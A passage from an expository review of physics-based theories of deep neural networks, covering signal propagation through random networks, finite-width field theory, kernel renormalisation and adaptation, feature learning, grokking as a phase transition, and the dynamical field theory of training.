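Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied the same reasoning to feedforward networks, with layers in place of time. Let each weight have variance V/N, and add to each neuron's input a random constant, its bias, with variance B. (The recursion for the Gaussian limit had V = 1 and B = 0.) In a wide network the inputs to the neurons of a layer are Gaussian, and their variance q follows

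qₗ₊₁ = V⟨σ(u)²⟩ + B,

where u is Gaussian with variance qₗ. With tanh as the nonlinear function, q often settles within 4 layers. The correlation c between two inputs has its own recursion and takes about 20 layers to settle. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. Whether two nearly identical inputs move together or apart depends on the slope of the recursion at that point,

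χ = V⟨σ′(u)²⟩,

with u at its settled variance. Poole and colleagues interpret χ as a stretch factor, because a small disturbance passing through one layer has its squared length multiplied by χ on average. The network is ordered if χ < 1, chaotic if χ > 1 and critical if χ = 1.

In the ordered phase small differences shrink by the factor χ at every layer, so they fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a depth of

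ξ = −1/ln χ.

This depth scale is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, about 100 layers for χ = 0.99, and infinite at the critical point.

In a tanh network without biases, each layer multiplies the variance of a small signal by V, because tanh(u) is almost equal to u when u is small. At V = 0.9 the depth scale is 9.5 layers, and 0.5 per cent of the variance remains after 50 layers (0.9⁵⁰). At V = 1 only the curvature of tanh shrinks the signal, reducing its variance q by about 2q² per layer. A signal that starts with variance 0.001 keeps 91 per cent of it after 50 layers.

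Multiplying the output by 14 would restore the signal lost at V = 0.9. Biases make the loss much harder to undo. With linear neurons, V = 0.9 and B = 0.1, two inputs that start with variance 1 and correlation c = 0.5 keep the same variance, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. But 1 − c is multiplied by 0.9 at each layer, so the correlation reaches 0.997 after 50 layers. By then, almost all of the activity comes from the biases, which are the same for every input.

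In the chaotic phase, a χ of 1.1 would multiply a tiny squared difference by 117 over 50 layers. The growth stops once the difference is no longer tiny, and c settles at a value c* below 1. Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. As their equations predicted, the circle contracted towards a point in the ordered phase and became a tangled curve in the chaotic phase. Its curvature there grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They also proved that shallow networks cannot compute such functions efficiently, which they see as explaining what depth contributes. However, a function that reacts strongly to tiny changes in its input is a poor starting point for learning.

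Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss by applying the chain rule from the top layer down. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) found that each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by the same χ, so gradients vanish before they reach the lower layers in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although both passes use the same weights. Even so, gradients measured in random networks of 240 layers, with 300 neurons per layer, rose or fell exponentially over many orders of magnitude at close to the predicted rate. The paper attributes deviations near the critical point mainly to the networks' finite width.

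### Predicted depth scales and trainable depths

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network is trainable only if information about the input can travel through it. In the ordered phase, the depth scale is −1/ln χ, where χ is the slope of the correlation recursion at c = 1. In the chaotic phase, they use the slope at c* instead, which gives the depth over which c approaches c*. The scale is finite on both sides of the transition and diverges as χ approaches 1.

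To test this, they trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers, with V between 1 and 4 and B = 0.05. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), two training algorithms, and 200 to 14,000 training steps. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ, whatever the data, algorithm or training time. Near the critical point, even the deepest networks trained.

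The theory predicted how the greatest trainable depth varies with V, but not the factor of 6, which Schoenholz and colleagues say they cannot explain. At that depth only e⁻⁶, or 0.25 per cent, of the signal is left. In a similar comparison, *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) puts the boundary at about 4.5ξ. The experiments also provide little information about how well the networks generalise. The networks that trained successfully fitted their training data perfectly and classified 98 per cent of new digits correctly, but only 55 per cent of new photographs.

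Dropout provided a better test of whether gradient size or the depth scale for correlations limits trainable depth. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so two copies of the same input pass through slightly different networks and drift apart. As a result, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point, and no choice of V makes the depth scale for correlations infinite. The average size of the gradients can still be stable, so if only gradient size mattered, very deep networks would remain trainable with dropout. But switching off just 1 per cent of the neurons reduced the greatest trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the depth scale for correlations predicted the trainable region well.

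The original analysis left out the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, because its q may never settle. On average, half of u² comes from positive values, so without biases each layer multiplies q by V/2. χ is also V/2, so the critical value is V = 2. He and co-authors had recommended this value for ReLU networks in 2015, and it has become a standard setting.

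Schoenholz and colleagues also left out convolutional networks, but suggested that the same critical point would govern many architectures. In 2018 Xiao and co-authors worked out the convolutional theory and used it to train networks of 10,000 layers without residual connections or normalisation. Training at this depth took more than setting χ to 1, which keeps the average squared length of a disturbance constant but can still let disturbances grow in some directions and shrink in others. Xiao and co-authors therefore chose random filters that preserve lengths in every direction.

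### Residual connections and normalisation

Most modern networks do not need such careful tuning, because they have residual connections. A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + a × (result of layer l).

The stretch factor is then 1 + a²χ, where χ is the stretch factor of the layer without the connection. A disturbance can no longer die out, but it can still grow over many layers. With a² = 1/L, the total growth over L layers is at most about e^χ, so for χ = 1 it stays below 2.72 at any depth.

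*Mechanics of deep neural networks beyond the Gaussian limit* (Fischer, 2025) uses field theory to calculate the best value of a. If a is too large, the signal grows until it reaches the flat parts of the nonlinear function, where different inputs give nearly the same output. The best value depends strongly on depth and only weakly on other settings, which would explain why scaling by depth works so widely.

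Layer normalisation rescales the activity of each layer to a fixed length, which would remedy the shrinking signal in the example without biases. But rescaling two vectors does not change the angle between them, so it cannot separate two inputs that have become almost identical. Batch normalisation instead rescales each neuron's input across a batch of examples. Yang and co-authors calculated in 2019 that this makes gradients explode with depth in networks without residual connections.

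### Finite width and the ratio of depth to width

In a random network of finite width, the leading departure from the Gaussian limit is the fourth cumulant, the part of the average product of four outputs that remains after subtracting the three products of pairwise correlations. Halverson calculates it for a network with one hidden layer. If the output weights aᵢ are Gaussian and all four outputs are for the same input x, his formula reduces to

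⟨f⁴⟩ − 3⟨f²⟩² = (3/N) ⟨a²⟩² × variance of σ(w·x)².

The output is Gaussian for fixed hidden weights, but its variance differs a little from one random network to the next. Across networks, the output therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The factor 1/N appears because the variance of the output is an average over N independent neurons.

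Physicists track such corrections with Feynman diagrams. Each line stands for a kernel K(x, x′). Each vertex, a point where four lines meet, stands for an interaction given by a fourth cumulant and contributes a factor of 1/N. Diagrams without vertices give the Gaussian result of the infinite-width limit, where the field is free of interactions, and diagrams with one vertex give the first correction. A loop can contribute a factor of N, from a sum over all neurons in a layer, which cancels one factor of 1/N.

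In a deep network, each layer passes on the fluctuations of the layers below and adds new ones of order 1/N, so the total after L layers is of order L/N. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, uses this ratio as its expansion parameter. The book starts from the first layer, where the inputs to the neurons are exactly Gaussian, and calculates how the fourth cumulant grows from layer to layer by averaging over the neurons below, a procedure that resembles renormalisation.

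Deep linear networks are simple enough to solve exactly. Take L layers of N linear neurons without biases, whose weights have variance 1/N, so that χ = 1. Let s be the squared signal, the average of h² over the neurons in a layer. For a given s, the neurons in the next layer are independent Gaussian variables with variance s. The new squared signal is therefore s multiplied by the average of N squared standard normal numbers. This random factor has mean 1 and variance 2/N, so its second moment is 1 + 2/N. The factors for different layers are independent, which gives

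⟨s²⟩/⟨s⟩² = (1 + 2/N)ᴸ.

For small L/N, this is about 1 + 2L/N, and the fourth cumulant of the output is about 6L/N if the input has s = 1. The table shows the result for 50 layers. The last two columns are approximations that treat ln s as normally distributed.

| Width | ⟨s²⟩/⟨s⟩² | Median of s | Middle two-thirds of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.69 | 0.61 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
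| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.995 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The average of s is exactly 1 at every width, because the weights are at their critical value. At width 100, a few networks with very large signals keep the average at 1, while the typical network loses about 40 per cent of its squared signal. For narrow deep networks, the critical condition therefore describes the average over many random draws much better than any single draw.

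### Field theories built from the network equations

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, write the network as a differential equation like the one from 1988, with biases, external input and noise added, and treat depth as time. They derive a field theory directly from this equation, which determines every interaction. They contrast this with earlier work that assumed a Gaussian action plus an f⁴ term and fitted the term's coefficient to simulated networks.

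First they write down the probability of a whole path h(t) through the network. A path is possible only if it obeys the equation at every step, and they enforce this with a second field h̃, the response field. The weights appear linearly in the resulting exponent, so averaging over Gaussian weights is easy and gives an interaction term

(V/2N) ∫∫ Σᵢ h̃ᵢ(t)h̃ᵢ(s) Σⱼ σ(hⱼ(t))σ(hⱼ(s)) dt ds.

The sum over j, divided by N, is a kernel between two depths. Replacing it with its average gives mean-field theory. The network is chaotic if a small distance between two copies with the same weights grows. The growth rate follows from an equation with the form of Schrödinger's equation for a particle in a potential well. When the decay term is −h, the Lyapunov exponent is −1 + √(1 − E₀), where E₀ is the lowest energy, so the distance grows if E₀ is negative. The boundary of chaos lies at V⟨σ′²⟩ = 1, in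 agreement with Poole and colleagues.

Grosvenor and Jefferson then calculate corrections to the correlation length, which is the depth scale in this theory. In one set of diagrams, which they call cacti, loops cancel every factor of 1/N. Another set, the mushrooms, contributes in proportion to the ratio of depth to width. The sums resemble those of the O(N) vector model, a standard theory of N interacting fields, with V as the interaction strength. They stress that the networks are not quantum, despite the name "quantum field theory".

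One aim of the calculation was to test whether finite width shifts the critical point, as earlier experiments had suggested. Both sets of diagrams changed the correlation length, but neither moved the critical point. Grosvenor and Jefferson advise scepticism about this result, because the expansion requires weak interactions and breaks down at the critical point. They also assume that the statistics have settled to a steady state, far from the first and last layers. The exact linear example never reaches such a state at V = 1, since its fluctuations grow with every layer. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin follow the layers one by one, so they do not need this assumption.

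The double integral over t and s arises because a recurrent network uses the same weights at all times. An ordinary feedforward network has independent weights in each layer, so its finite-width corrections may differ, even though the condition for chaos is the same.

The contributions of the cactus diagrams do not shrink as the width N grows, so Grosvenor and Jefferson conclude that mean-field theory is not exact even at infinite width, whereas the Gaussian limit is. They leave open whether the Gaussian kernel already includes these contributions. If it does, the apparent conflict disappears.

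### From initialisation to training

All these calculations are for networks with random weights. *NN/QFT correspondence* (Jefferson, 2025) likewise presents the field theory as a description of networks at initialisation. How much of the theory still applies after training depends on how far the weights move from their initial values.

In the infinite-width limit under gradient flow, the parameters hardly move, so χ keeps its initial value and helps determine the neural tangent kernel Θ. Each layer's contribution to Θ(x, x) is multiplied by χ once for every layer above it. In an ordered network, only roughly the top ξ layers contribute much, so the network learns almost as if the lower layers were frozen.

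Under Langevin training with weight decay, the network's weights eventually stop depending on their initial values, but the prior P₀ has the same form as a random initialisation. A penalty of λθ²/2 on each weight θ gives it a prior variance of T/λ, so V = NT/λ. The ordered and chaotic phases then describe the functions that are likely under the prior, and the strength of the weight decay determines the phase.

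At finite width, training changes the kernel. Fischer calculates the kernels of fully connected networks after Bayesian training and finds that they adapt to the target function, which the infinite-width kernel cannot do. They can adapt because the kernel fluctuates between random networks, so training can favor kernels that fit the data better. These fluctuations are larger near the critical point, so the choice of V affects both how much a network can adapt its features and how deep it can be.

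## Feature learning as interaction between neurons

Outside the Gaussian limit, hidden neurons adapt to the task. Physicists attribute this to interactions between the neurons. The neurons are independent at initialisation, but the training data couple them because the loss depends only on their combined output. The resulting theories match simulations of small networks fairly well, and some predict that feature learning begins suddenly at a critical amount of data. It is less clear that this explains grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples.

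### How data couple neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = N^(−γ) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where the exponent γ sets the scale of the output. Noisy training with weight decay multiplies the Gaussian prior over the weights by exp(−squared error/2T). The squared error contains the square of the sum over neurons, and therefore products of the form aᵢaⱼ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wⱼ·x). Because of these products, the probability of one neuron's weights after training depends on the weights of all the others.

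*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) sorts the terms by their effect. One penalises neurons with large outputs, and another favours neurons whose outputs correlate with the target. The coupling term depends on how similar the outputs of two neurons are across the training examples. If one neuron has already corrected an error, a second neuron that makes the same correction will overshoot the target.

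The strength of this coupling depends on γ. To produce an output of size 1, the average of aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) over the neurons must be N^(γ−1). With standard scaling, γ = 1/2, this is 0.01 for a layer of 10,000 neurons. A typical neuron contributes about ±1 at random, so a tiny shift in each is enough. With mean-field scaling, γ = 1, the average must be 1, so the neurons have to change substantially however many there are. The name is confusing because mean-field theory can be applied to networks with either scaling. Mean-field scaling is also the starting point for transferring training settings between model sizes.

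With standard scaling, the ratio of the number of examples P to the width N also matters. The probability that a random network's kernel differs from the average by a fixed factor falls exponentially with N, but the improvement in fit from such a kernel adds up over the P examples. Feature learning can therefore be strong when P and N are comparable, a setting physicists call the proportional regime.

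### Kernel scaling

In 2021 Li and Sompolinsky found that in deep linear networks this competition changes only the overall size of the kernel. The argument is short for one hidden layer with σ(u) = u, standard scaling and output weights of variance 1. For fixed output weights aᵢ, the output is a sum of Gaussian hidden weights, so it is exactly Gaussian with covariance sK, where K is the NNGP kernel and s is the average of aᵢ² over the neurons. A random linear network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes that differ only in scale, and s is close to 1 when N is large.

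Suppose that training has no noise and that K is invertible on the training inputs. Up to constants, the negative log probability of s after training is

(N/2)(s − ln s) + (P/2)(r/s + ln s), with r = (1/P) Σ yᵤ [K⁻¹]ᵤᵥ yᵥ.

The first part comes from the prior and the second from the data. The number r compares the training answers with the outputs of a random network, and it averages 1 if the answers really came from one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the self-consistency equation

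s = 1 − P/N + (P/N) × r/s.

For P/N = 0.5 and r = 4, this becomes s² − 0.5s − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is s = 1.69. The trained network then behaves as if its kernel were 69 per cent larger than at initialisation. Other values show the effect of the ratio:

| P/N | s for r = 4 | s for r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.90 | 0.29 |

Mean-field scaling divides K by N, which multiplies r by N. With 10,000 neurons and 100 examples, this changes the 1.03 in the first row to 20.5.

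In 2023, Pacelli and co-authors extended the approach to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They again found that a single factor multiplies the NNGP kernel, although *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) describes the justification as informal.

Multiplying the kernel by a common factor s cannot change the order in which a network learns the components of its target. Without noise, s cancels from the average prediction, which contains one kernel and one inverse kernel, and changes only the spread between trained networks. With noise, multiplying the kernel by s has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge T by s.

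### Kernel adaptation

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel developed an approximation in which the shape of the kernel changes as well. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use it in the following form. Each hidden neuron is an independent draw from a distribution proportional to exp(−S[w]). For weights with prior variance 1/d and output weights of variance 1, the action is

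S[w] = (d/2)|w|² − (1/2N) [Σ tᵤ σ(w·xᵤ)]², with tᵤ = (yᵤ − f(xᵤ))/T.

The second term makes neurons more probable if their outputs correlate with the errors that the average network still makes. Those errors depend in turn on the neurons, through the kernel and the regression formula:

K_ad(x, x′) = ⟨σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)⟩, f = K_ad (K_ad + T·I)⁻¹ y.

To solve the equations, one guesses the errors, computes the distribution of w, then computes the kernel and the new errors, and repeats until nothing changes. Each neuron interacts only with averages over all neurons, an approximation that becomes exact for mean-field scaling at infinite width.

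With linear neurons the action remains quadratic, and training increases the variance of w only along one direction, Σ tᵤxᵤ, so the kernel gains a spike in that direction and is otherwise unchanged. In a nonlinear network, the larger variance also increases the kernel's eigenvalues for nonlinear functions of the input's component along this direction, such as its cube. The network can then learn these functions from fewer examples than a fixed kernel would need.

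Baglioni and colleagues point out that the two approximations describe different kernels, so their different results do not contradict each other. Kernel adaptation tracks the actual correlations between hidden activations, whereas kernel scaling produces an effective kernel for calculating outputs. Even for a linear network, the first gives a spike and the second a common factor. Helias and colleagues present both approximations and connect them, following later work by Rubin and co-authors.

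The linear example shows how they fit together. The spike lies along the function that the network has learned, so stretching the kernel there has the same effect on the average prediction as stretching it everywhere. Inserting the spike into the regression formula gives the prediction of a kernel sK, where at zero noise

s = 1 + (P/N) × r/s.

This equation differs from the earlier one only in lacking the −P/N term, which comes from variation between trained networks. This form of kernel adaptation neglects that variation. For P/N = 0.5 and r = 4, s is 2 instead of 1.69. In the example with mean-field scaling, both equations give 20.5.

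### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

Extending kernel adaptation to deep networks requires a P × P matrix for every layer. Baglioni and colleagues look for a description with fewer variables. If the activations in a layer were Gaussian, the layer's kernel on the training set would follow a Wishart distribution, the distribution of an average of products of Gaussian vectors. They assume that the kernels of nonlinear layers fluctuate in the same way, which is the "ansatz" of the name. Along any fixed vector, the fluctuations of a Wishart matrix reduce to a single random number with a known distribution, so the theory needs at most L numbers for L hidden layers. In fully connected networks with one output, these numbers rescale the kernel.

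They tested this on standard image data sets. In one comparison, they used MNIST digits, 200 neurons per layer and the error function as nonlinearity, and sampled trained networks by a Langevin method at T = 0.1. Across experiments with up to about ten layers and around a thousand examples, they report very good overall agreement and better predictions than the infinite-width limit gives. They also found systematic deviations, especially when both the depth and the data set were large.

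The theory predicts smooth learning curves, not a critical point at which features appear. In networks deeper than five layers, however, the researchers observed metastability, in which training stays for a long time in a state that is not the most probable one. They also applied the theory to mean-field scaling, and attribute the better generalisation under that scaling mainly to a smaller spread between trained networks, with little change in the average prediction. A common scale factor would have this effect at low noise. For convolutional networks, the corresponding theory instead rescales the kernel differently for different parts of the image.

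### A sudden onset in a simple model

Göring and colleagues look for the simplest theory in which features appear suddenly. They replace the influence of all other neurons on a given neuron with its average, and solve for that one neuron using the actual training set. They test the theory on sparse parity, where each input is a string of +1s and −1s and the answer is the product of the entries at a few fixed positions. The network has 512 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer.

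The order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases, is the fraction m of the target that the average network has learned. It obeys an equation of the form

m = C(1 − m)A,

where C grows as the noise decreases and A measures how well the neurons align with the target. If the distribution of neurons were fixed, A would be constant and m = CA/(1 + CA) would rise smoothly with falling noise, as in kernel regression. In the mean-field theory, A depends on the data. With few examples, the prior keeps the weights spread evenly over all directions and m stays at zero. At a critical number of examples the pull of the data overcomes the prior, the neurons turn towards the relevant inputs, and m rises abruptly.

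Networks trained with noise showed such a jump, and the theory predicted its position semi-quantitatively, but after the transition their error fell much faster than predicted. Göring and colleagues attribute this to competition between neurons. Neurons that start with better alignment receive larger gradients and align further. As they reduce the error, the other neurons receive weaker gradients, and weight decay dominates. With 100 examples, below the transition, almost no neuron had specialised. With 1,000, most still had not, but a few had aligned strongly.

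An average neuron cannot represent this division of labour. The researchers therefore gave each input coordinate its own prior variance, which the theory adjusts to the data. They report that the extended theory quantitatively matches the measured learning curves across data set sizes and noise levels. They added these variances after seeing the simple theory fail, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. They also prove that the change removes a penalty proportional to the number of inputs, which would explain how a network can ignore irrelevant inputs with little penalty.

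### Optimal learning with as many weights as examples

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, go beyond the proportional regime. They let the network's width grow in proportion to the input dimension d and the number of examples in proportion to d², so there are roughly as many examples as weights. A "student" network learns from noisy answers produced by a random "teacher" network of the same architecture. Barbier and colleagues use the replica method to calculate the lowest average error any learner could achieve, and which of the teacher's features an optimal student has learned.

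Barbier and colleagues predict two phases. With few examples, the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function and as much of the quadratic part as possible, without reproducing any individual teacher neuron. They call this phase universal because the error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Above a critical value of P/d², the student enters the specialisation phase, in which its individual neurons align with individual teacher neurons. With a tanh nonlinearity, which has no quadratic part, the error stays constant before the transition and then drops suddenly.

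Teacher neurons with large output weights affect the answers most, and the student learns them first. If the output weights take only two magnitudes, there are two transitions, one after the other. In one example with d = 200 and 100 hidden tanh neurons, the second occurs at P/d² ≈ 5, or about 200,000 examples for 20,000 hidden weights. If the output weights are Gaussian, the theory predicts a continuous sequence of transitions.

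In networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian output weights, the layer nearest the input specialises first. For three or more layers, the theory has been solved only for nonlinear functions without a linear or quadratic part. In that case, all layers specialise at the same amount of data, but the student network recovers the lower layers more accurately. Deeper teacher networks require more examples per layer.

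How well the theory matches simulation depends on where the simulation starts. The researchers sampled students from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that explores a distribution by simulating a moving particle. When the sampler started at the teacher's own weights, the errors and alignments closely matched the predictions. This confirms the theory's description of the specialised state, but a real learner does not know the teacher's weights beforehand. From a random start, the sampler quickly reached the predicted error of the universal phase and stayed there. The time to escape this phase grew exponentially with d for teachers with discrete output weights, but the tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights.

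Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, got stuck in much the same way. Its error levelled off near that of the universal phase with tanh neurons, and at twice that value with ReLU neurons. A single network drawn from the posterior is expected to have twice the error of an average over many. Students with 500 hidden neurons, learning from a teacher with 100, reached about 1.2 times the universal error, the value predicted for an average of five draws. In these tests, a larger network helped Adam average over poor solutions but did not help it find the specialised one.

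The calculation is not a mathematical proof, but Barbier and colleagues believe it is exact for some nonlinear functions. For a quadratic one, its equations seem to predict specialisation in narrower layers, which a rigorous result rules out. The two results differ by at most about 1 per cent in the log partition function per example, and numerical error may be the cause.

### Grokking as a phase transition

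Power and co-authors described grokking in 2022. They trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition (modulo 11, 9 + 5 is 3). The networks soon fitted the training examples but failed on new ones. Long after training accuracy had become perfect, accuracy on new examples rose quickly.

Rubin and colleagues explain the sudden change as a first-order phase transition, like that from vapour to water. In such a transition two distinct states compete, and the more probable one changes at a critical point. Their first example is a network with one hidden layer and the error function as nonlinearity, which learns a target with a linear and a cubic part,

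y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x.

The order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the alignment of a hidden neuron with the relevant direction w*. Their kernel adaptation equations then reduce to an action for this one number:

S(Φ) = d [Φ²/2σ_w² − (2u/π) g (b − 2cg)²], with g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²).

Here σ_w²/d is the prior variance of the hidden weights, and b and c are the linear and cubic parts of the target that the network has not yet learned. The control parameter is

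u = P²σ_a²/(T²dN),

where σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. The first term of S favours Φ = 0, where the neuron ignores the target, and the second favours alignment. If b and c have opposite signs, the bracket grows with alignment, which allows separate minima to form away from zero.

For ε = −0.3, the only relevant minimum when u is below about 30.2 is at Φ = 0. At that value of u, two others near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as deep as the one at Φ = 0. Only a fraction of the neurons moves to the new minima, just enough to keep all three equally deep, as droplets form in a vapour at constant pressure. If all the neurons moved at once, the errors b and c would shrink and the new minima would disappear. With more data, the remaining neurons follow.

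The researchers varied the noise to cross the transition and found that the predicted distribution of Φ matched the one in trained networks well on both sides. They also derived where the transition occurs for modular addition in a network whose neurons square their inputs.

The results above describe the state that training eventually reaches, as a function of data, noise and width, whereas grokking is a delay during training. A first-order transition suggests a reason for such a delay. Training starts near Φ = 0, and a neuron must cross a barrier to reach the aligned state, even when that state is more probable. The barrier is proportional to d because the action is, so the waiting time under noisy training should grow exponentially with d. Barbier and colleagues measured such exponential waiting times in their own setting. But the length of the delay also depends on the starting weights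 and the training algorithm, and neither appears in an equilibrium distribution.

To simplify the equations, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test error that defines grokking, although they show separately that the feature learning also occurs with finite data sets. Their theory therefore accounts well for a sudden change in features, but it does not calculate how long a network will memorise before it generalises.

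In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change is a phase transition. Every change in a finite system is somewhat gradual, so physicists test for a phase transition by comparing systems of increasing size. Bi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of fixed architecture on addition modulo a prime p, and treated p as the system size. The control parameter was the fraction of all p² sums included in the training set. The order parameter was how concentrated the network's hidden activity was in its five strongest directions. They ran 50 training runs for each condition, first with 13 primes and then with six larger ones up to 397.

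At a true transition, a certain ratio of moments of the order parameter takes the same value for all sizes, so its curves for different p cross at one point. The measured curves crossed close together, at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. The variation between runs also peaked near the transition. A power law fitted the growth of this peak with p better than a curve that levels off, by a difference of 16.8 in AIC, a measure of relative fit. This is strong evidence against that particular curve, but it does not exclude every gradual alternative.

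Whether the transition is first-order remains open. At the two largest primes the moment ratio became negative, as expected for a first-order transition, but the runs did not fall into two separate groups. This counts only weakly against Rubin and colleagues, because in their mixed phase both kinds of neuron exist within each network. Bi and colleagues, too, measured final states, so their result supports a transition as the amount of data varies but is not direct evidence about the delay.

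### Objections to the theories

Critics can object that the data are artificial. Barbier and colleagues replaced their Gaussian inputs with MNIST images, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, and the theory still predicted the errors well except when examples were few. But the answers still came from a teacher network with random weights. They defend this choice on the grounds that neural networks can represent very general functions, but a random network is not a typical example of the functions people want to learn. Baglioni and colleagues' tests on benchmark images are more realistic in this respect, though they cover only about a thousand examples at a time.

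The networks are also small and mostly shallow. The optimal-learning theory covers any depth, but for more than two hidden layers it requires an unusual nonlinear function, and the simulations with three layers used inputs of only 30 to 50 dimensions. Barbier and colleagues reply that language models contain multilayer perceptrons and that efficient training increases the number of weights and the amount of data in equal proportion, as in the theory. This numerical similarity does not show that attention layers trained on text go through the same transitions.

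The assumption of equilibrium is harder to defend, because training got stuck in the simulations. In the shallow networks, the theory still predicted the error at which this happened, because the metastable states are also solutions of its equations. With two hidden layers, Monte Carlo sampling stopped at a solution in which only the first layer had specialised, whereas Adam stopped earlier, at the universal solution. Barbier and colleagues could not say why. According to Foffano, in *How AI Learns*, the team plans to study whether practical algorithms can reach the optimal performance.

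Finally, solving the equations may take more computation than training the network. With 1,000 examples, a kernel matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries, whereas two layers of 200 neurons have 40,000 weights between them. Baglioni and colleagues make this criticism of kernel adaptation. Their own theory reduces the unknowns to one per layer, although it still requires the NNGP kernel for all pairs of examples. Rubin and colleagues reduce them to one or two by choosing targets with a simple structure. In such cases, the formula for u can replace many training runs. For example, it implies that doubling the number of examples shifts a network towards the transition as much as dividing its width by four.

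## The dynamics of training and the transfer of settings between model sizes

Equilibrium theories describe only the end state of training, so they cannot be used to calculate how long a network memorises before it generalises. That calculation requires a probability distribution over whole training histories. Physicists have constructed one, and its predictions closely match the behaviour of small networks, although solving its equations can take more computation than training the networks. A related and much simpler calculation has been more useful in practice because it lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

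### A probability distribution over training histories

Take a single weight θ that changes as dθ/dt = F(θ) + noise, where F is −η times the slope of the loss. Ringel and colleagues treat such equations with the Martin-Siggia-Rose-De Dominicis-Janssen (MSRDJ) method, named after the physicists who developed it. The method cuts time into short steps of length ε:

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + εF(θₙ₋₁) + ξₙ,

where ξₙ is Gaussian noise with variance σ²ε. Grosvenor and Jefferson used the same approach for signals passing through a random network. The method enforces each step with a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike that is zero unless the two sides agree. It then writes each spike as an integral of exp[θ̃ × (left side − right side)] over an auxiliary variable θ̃, which takes imaginary values. After averaging over the noise and shrinking ε to zero, the probability of a history is the integral of exp(−S)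 over all θ̃(t), with the action

S = −∫ [θ̃(dθ/dt − F(θ)) + σ²θ̃²/2] dt.

Integrating over θ̃ gives each history a probability proportional to exp[−∫(dθ/dt − F)² dt/2σ²], so a history that requires a lot of noise is improbable. Physicists usually keep θ̃ because it simplifies averaging over random quantities inside F, such as the initial weights.

Two kinds of average summarise the histories. The correlation function, ⟨θ(t)θ(s)⟩, measures how the weight's values at two times are related. The response function, −⟨θ(t)θ̃(s)⟩, measures how much a small push at time s changes the weight at a later time t. If F = −kθ, for example, the response is e^(−k(t−s)), and in the steady state the correlation is the same exponential multiplied by σ²/(2k). Away from equilibrium the two functions have no such simple relation, so both must be calculated.

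The probabilities of all histories add up to one for every training set, so one can average over training sets directly, without the replica method that equilibrium theories need.

### From the tangent kernel to equilibrium

Ringel and colleagues apply the method to a network with one hidden layer under Langevin training. Let f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√d), where all weights start with variance 1 and weight decay holds them there in the absence of data. At infinite width, the average output starts at zero and obeys

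f(x,t) = −η ∫₀ᵗ Σ M(t,s) (f(xᵤ,s) − yᵤ) ds,

M(t,s) = e^(−ηT(t−s)) Φ(t,s) + e^(−2ηT(t−s)) Φ′(t,s) x·xᵤ/d.

The sum runs over the training examples u. Φ(t,s) is the average of the product of σ(w·x/√d) at time t and σ(w·xᵤ/√d) at time s, and Φ′ is the same average with σ replaced by its slope. The memory function M measures how much an error at time s still affects the output at time t. Its first term comes from training the output weights and its second from training the hidden weights. The exponentials appear because noise and weight decay gradually erase what the weights have learned.

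At times much shorter than 1/(ηT), decay is negligible and M equals the neural tangent kernel Θ, so the network follows gradient flow with a fixed kernel. At long times the errors stop changing, so M affects f only through the total area under it. M is the derivative of −e^(−ηT(t−s)) Φ(t,s)/(ηT) with respect to t, so this area is K/(ηT), where K is the equilibrium (NNGP) kernel. Substituting this area into the equation for f gives f = −(1/T) Σ K(x,xᵤ)(f(xᵤ) − yᵤ), whose solution is Gaussian process regression with ridge T.

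The two kernels therefore apply to different stages of the same training run. With a learning rate of 0.01 and T = 0.001, the transition between them takes on the order of 100,000 steps. The hidden weights move in this limit, but noise and decay move them almost as they would without data, so the network learns no features.

### Kernels that change during training

In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) obtain feature learning at infinite width by dividing the output by γ₀N instead of √N. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, and taking γ₀ → 0 recovers the fixed tangent kernel. They use gradient flow without noise, so the only randomness is in the initial weights.

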